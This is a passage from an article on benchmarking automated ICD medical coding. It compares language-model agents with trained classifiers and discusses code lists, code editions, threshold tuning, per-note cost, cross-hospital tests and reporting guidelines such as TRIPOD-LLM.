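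Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much a restricted list can help. When they limited their model's output to the codes that occur in each benchmark, precision rose from 62.2% to 74.8% on ACI-BENCH and from 57.3% to 61.8% on MDACE. Recall didn't change, so the list only removed wrong codes. The number of false positives per true positive is $1/P - 1$, so the share that the list removed on ACI-BENCH is

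$$1 - \frac{1/0.748 - 1}{1/0.622 - 1} \approx 0.45$$

The list corrected nearly half of the model's wrong additions on ACI-BENCH without improving how the model interpreted the notes. On MDACE, the share is about 17%.

The list of codes given to a system should contain only codes from the training notes, because a list drawn from the whole benchmark gives away part of the answer. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* uses the 50 most frequent codes in the training set for its top-50 tests. Codes that occur only in the test notes should stay in the reference answers, where they count as omissions for every system that can't output them.

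For MDACE, a list drawn from MIMIC-IV's training notes would have about 16,000 diagnosis codes instead of 1,000. At roughly 14 tokens per code, including the full list would add more than 220,000 tokens to every prompt, so most language-model systems would have to search the list instead.

A paper should also state whether it restricts the codes before or after the model answers. Zhang and colleagues report unchanged recall, which suggests that they removed forbidden codes afterward. A model that gets the list of permitted codes beforehand can choose one of them instead of a forbidden code, which may also raise recall.

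Running both tests can double the cost of evaluating a language-model system. The classifier needs only one run because its label set stays the same and only the scoring changes.

### Match the documents and the code edition

Both systems should receive the same documents, and those documents should contain the evidence for the reference codes. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model to search MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries for a passage supporting each of 1.77 million assigned codes. The model found no supporting passage for 20.6% of the codes. It probably overlooked some passages, so the true share of unsupported codes may be lower.

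If the figure is right, a system that outputs every supported code and nothing else would have a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.88. A classifier could score higher by learning which unsupported codes the hospital usually adds. Reporting recall separately for codes with and without evidence in the note would show how much of a classifier's lead comes from such guesses. This requires evidence annotations, and expert ones exist for only a few hundred charts.

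Using the full chart would solve the problem more directly, but MIMIC-IV doesn't include it.

The code list, index and guidelines in an agent's look-up tools should all come from the edition that the hospital's coders used. Otherwise the agent can lose points for following newer rules, as in the earlier example of F32.A. Yock and colleagues built all of their agent's tools from the 2020 files.

No single code edition fits every MIMIC-IV note, and a note's exact year is often unknown. Where a revision split a code, researchers could accept either the old code or its replacement, such as A04.7 or A04.72 for a first *Clostridium difficile* infection. Someone would have to list the equivalent codes by hand, but the list would be short for the four yearly editions involved.

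### Have coders check the disagreements

Some apparent errors come from an incomplete reference. In the ACI-BENCH note about a tennis player, Zhang and colleagues' model found the correct code for the sprained wrist. It also added W22.8XXA for striking an object and Y93.73 for playing a racquet sport. The reference contains only the sprain code, so F1 is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra codes follow the guidelines and that the benchmark is missing them. But the official guidelines have no national requirement to report external causes, so leaving them out is also acceptable, and a fair score would not penalize either choice.

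Professional coders could review a sample of the codes on which each system disagrees with the reference, without knowing which system produced them. They should check the codes a system omits as well as those it adds, since a hospital's code may have no support in the note. At half an hour per inpatient case, reviewing 150 notes would take one coder about 75 hours. A well-funded study could pay for that, but not for a review of the nearly 20,000 test notes in the benchmark by Edin and colleagues.

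### Retrain and tune the baselines

A score copied from another paper can't replace a new run on the same notes. The Northwestern researchers set a good example by retraining and tuning all their classifiers. Doing this for a model as small as PLM-ICD doesn't take much compute.

A language model can look better than it is when it is compared with a classifier whose decision threshold has not been tuned. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with older classifiers on discharge summaries from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. On one test set, a BERT classifier had a precision of 0.875 but an F1 of only 0.421, which implies a recall of about 0.28. High precision with such low recall suggests that the classifier's threshold was too high. The best language model had an F1 of 0.779, and lowering the classifier's threshold might remove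 some of that lead.

A precision-recall curve avoids part of this problem. The researcher plots the classifier's precision and recall at every threshold and marks the language-model system as a single point on the same graph. Suppose the language model has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.50. If the classifier has a precision of 0.66 at that recall, the classifier is better at that recall level, whatever threshold its developers chose. The comparison works best on a restricted label set, where both systems can output the same codes.

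Prompts need the same scrutiny as thresholds. A developer who reads a model's mistakes on sample notes and rewrites the prompt is tuning the system, even if the model's weights never change. The prompt that Yock and colleagues published instructs the agent to assign Y92.9, the code for an unspecified place, when a note doesn't state where an injury happened. Under the official guidelines, coders shouldn't use Y92.9 in that case. The instruction may reflect the habits of MIMIC's coders. If so, it would give the agent some of the local knowledge that a classifier gets from training.

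Teams whose systems are being compared should tune on the same validation notes and fix their settings before they see any test results. They should also report how many prompts or configurations they tried. This is hard for outsiders to verify. Small datasets also leave little to tune on. ACI-BENCH, for example, has only 20 validation notes.

### Report code frequency and cost

Results should come with paired confidence intervals and separate scores for rare, uncommon and common codes. Researchers should choose the frequency cut-offs for these groups in advance, because different cut-offs can change which system scores highest.

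A plain total over Yock and colleagues' sample, with its many rare codes, doesn't represent ordinary patients. Weighting each group of notes by its size corrects this. If group $g$ has $N_g$ notes in the full test set and $n_g$ in the sample, each sampled note stands for $w_g = N_g/n_g$ notes, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2\sum_g w_g\,TP_g}{\sum_g w_g\,(2\,TP_g + FP_g + FN_g)}$$

For example, if a group has 6,000 notes and the sample includes 50 of them, each sampled note counts 120 times. The estimate then depends heavily on a few notes from the largest group, so its confidence interval may be wide.

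Papers should also report the cost per note. These are the averages for the agent by Yock and colleagues, without suggestions from PLM-ICD:

| Language model | Seconds per note | Tokens per note | Tool calls | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 19,400 | 59 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 | 25,600 | 64 | 0% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 224 | 26,300 | 78 | 12% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 265 | 27,400 | 73 | 6% |
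| Kimi K2.5 | 358 | 35,400 | 87 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 363 | 26,200 | 71 | 8% |

The token counts are estimated from the number of characters. The actual bill could be higher, because a model may have to reprocess the earlier conversation at each step.

When a run failed, the program submitted the codes the agent had already found and scored them as usual. This is the right rule because leaving out notes with failed runs would probably remove many of the hardest ones.

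An agent that takes 204 seconds per note would need 47 days to code all 19,931 test notes in the benchmark by Edin and colleagues, working through them one at a time. Running many agents at once would be faster but wouldn't lower the cost, so researchers will probably keep testing agents on samples. The classifier's costs should include its initial training and any retraining when the code list changes.

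### Test at a second hospital

A test at another hospital helps separate coding skill from local habits. Dai and colleagues tested models trained in Kaohsiung, without retraining, on notes from a hospital in Taitung. The best language model scored 0.802 on held-out notes from Kaohsiung, 0.779 on notes collected there several years later, and 0.636 on the Taitung notes. The BERT classifier's precision fell from 0.875 on the later Kaohsiung notes to 0.137 in Taitung.

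This is good evidence that scores from one hospital can overstate performance at another, even within one country. It is weaker evidence that language models adapt better than classifiers, because the classifiers were older designs such as BERT and BiGRU, and PLM-ICD might have transferred better. The coders in Kaohsiung were also using an earlier version of the system when they coded the later notes. If they accepted its suggestions, the reference codes may have shifted toward the models' answers.

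PLM-ICD also performs poorly on unfamiliar notes. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 120,000 documents, nearly all from MIMIC-IV, and tested it on the outpatient notes of ACI-BENCH. Its recall was 65.2% and its precision was 12.5%, so it output about five codes for every reference code, as one would expect from a model that had learned to produce the long code lists of inpatient notes.

A lower score at a second hospital can also mean that its patients are harder to code. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of early warning models for intensive care, cautions that differences in patient mix can distort tests at a new hospital. It recommends also training a model on the new hospital's data alone, if there is enough, and reporting its score as an "oracle" for comparison. The study found that models often need recalibration at a new site.

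For medical coding, a complete test would include five scores, all on the same notes from the new hospital:

| System | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| Classifier from the old hospital, unchanged | Performance on the first day |
| The same classifier, with its threshold tuned on local notes | How much of the drop a simple adjustment can repair |
| Classifier trained on the new hospital's notes | What a local classifier can achieve |
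| Language-model system without local notes | Performance on the first day |
| Language-model system with the same local notes as the local classifier | What it gains from local data |

The main obstacle is access, since a research team would need an agreement with another hospital.

### Is training on the hospital's own notes unfair?

PLM-ICD usually trains on notes from the same hospital as the test notes, while most language-model systems get few or none of these. Motzfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that this could give PLM-ICD an unfair advantage. They also point out that the notes don't support many of the codes in MIMIC-IV, so PLM-ICD might have done better with cleaner training data from elsewhere.

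Local training lets a classifier score well by copying the hospital's omissions, as in the earlier smoking example. Gains from this copying shouldn't count as evidence that one system is better at medical coding in general.

The argument for training a classifier on past records from the hospital where it is tested is that local knowledge is part of the job. Human coders learn their employer's policies, and nobody considers it cheating when an experienced coder does better than a new one. Most hospitals that might buy a coding system already have years of coded records, which are the most relevant training data available. A test that excluded them would underestimate how well a classifier could do at that hospital.

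Language models can also learn from local records, as the small ones in the Northwestern study did. Researchers could therefore remove the imbalance in most studies by giving both systems the same records.

Whether they should depends on what the system is for:

| Intended use | Local training notes | Test notes | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital wants to automate its own coding | For both systems | Later notes from the same hospital | The hospital's codes, with a sample checked |
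| A company wants to sell to hospitals without usable records | For neither | Notes from hospitals that neither system has seen | Codes by independent coders |
| An auditor wants to find missed codes | Optional for both | Notes from the hospital under audit | Codes by independent coders |
| A hospital switches to a new edition | None with the new codes yet | Notes coded under the new edition | Codes from the new edition |

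Local training is a legitimate strength for a hospital automating its own coding, but it can be a serious weakness for an auditor, because a classifier that has learned the hospital's omissions may miss the codes the auditor is looking for. Just after the code edition changes, neither system has directly relevant examples. Motzfeldt and colleagues note that their workflow would then need only new reference files.

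The same system can therefore outperform a rival on one test and underperform it on another, and both results can be valid. A paper that makes a general claim should report results with and without local notes. A curve showing each system's score after 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 local notes would be even better, because a hospital could look up the result for an archive the size of its own.

Some language models may need only a small number of complete documents for training. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 248 annotated documents and 200,000 short phrases matched to codes. It scored 57.2% on MDACE with the full code list, compared with 54.8% for PLM-ICD. But 181 of the documents came from MDACE, and many of the phrases came from MIMIC-IV, so the model also had plenty of local data in the form of short phrases.

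### Published recommendations

In their review of coding workflows, Gan and colleagues make eight recommendations for research on automated coding:

1. Don't validate a method only on the top 50 codes.
2. Report more scores that don't depend on a threshold, since different codes may need different thresholds.
3. Report the area under the precision-recall curve as well as the usual AUC.
4. Include exact match and the Jaccard score, which allow comparison with human coders.
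5. Study which cases to automate and which to leave to people.
6. Create datasets for other types of care.
7. Use MIMIC to develop tools that suggest codes or check a coder's work.
8. Include the order of the codes in the evaluation.

The recommendations on thresholds and AUC suit classifiers better than language models that return only a list of codes. The most useful requirement to add would be scoring code order. MIMIC records the order, but researchers rarely score it, even though the principal diagnosis, which is listed first, helps determine payment. A simple start would be to report how often a system puts the right diagnosis first. PLM-ICD would need an extra step to pick a principal diagnosis.

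It makes sense for software to code the easy cases and people to code the rest, but the easy cases may be hard to identify. Gan and colleagues found that only about 4% of MIMIC-IV stays have two or fewer different three-character diagnosis categories, while more than half have at least six. A hospital therefore can't simply automate coding for all patients with a particular disease. A fair comparison could let each system skip some notes, and report both the share it skipped and its accuracy on the rest.

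The eight recommendations focus on classifiers and MIMIC. They don't cover candidate lists for language models, the code edition used in look-up tools, access to validation notes or the cost per note.

Broader reporting standards fill some of these gaps. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical research. It covers the dates of the oldest and newest texts, the data used to develop prompts, the choice of thresholds, comparisons with other systems, the computing resources required and the intended use. For closed models, it also includes the date of the test, which matters because a provider may change a model without changing its name. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is a newer international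 consensus guideline on the same subject.

Australia's Health Information Management Association developed a guideline specifically for medical coding, intended for healthcare organizations and software companies, according to mivision's *AI Clinical Coding Guidelines* (2025). Pulse+IT, a digital health news service, describes it as guidance on adopting AI, so it serves a different purpose from a benchmark protocol.

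TRIPOD-LLM is the most useful of these for comparing systems, but it mainly covers what researchers disclose. Researchers could complete the whole checklist and still count an agent's correct rare codes as errors, as long as they described the filter that excluded those codes.
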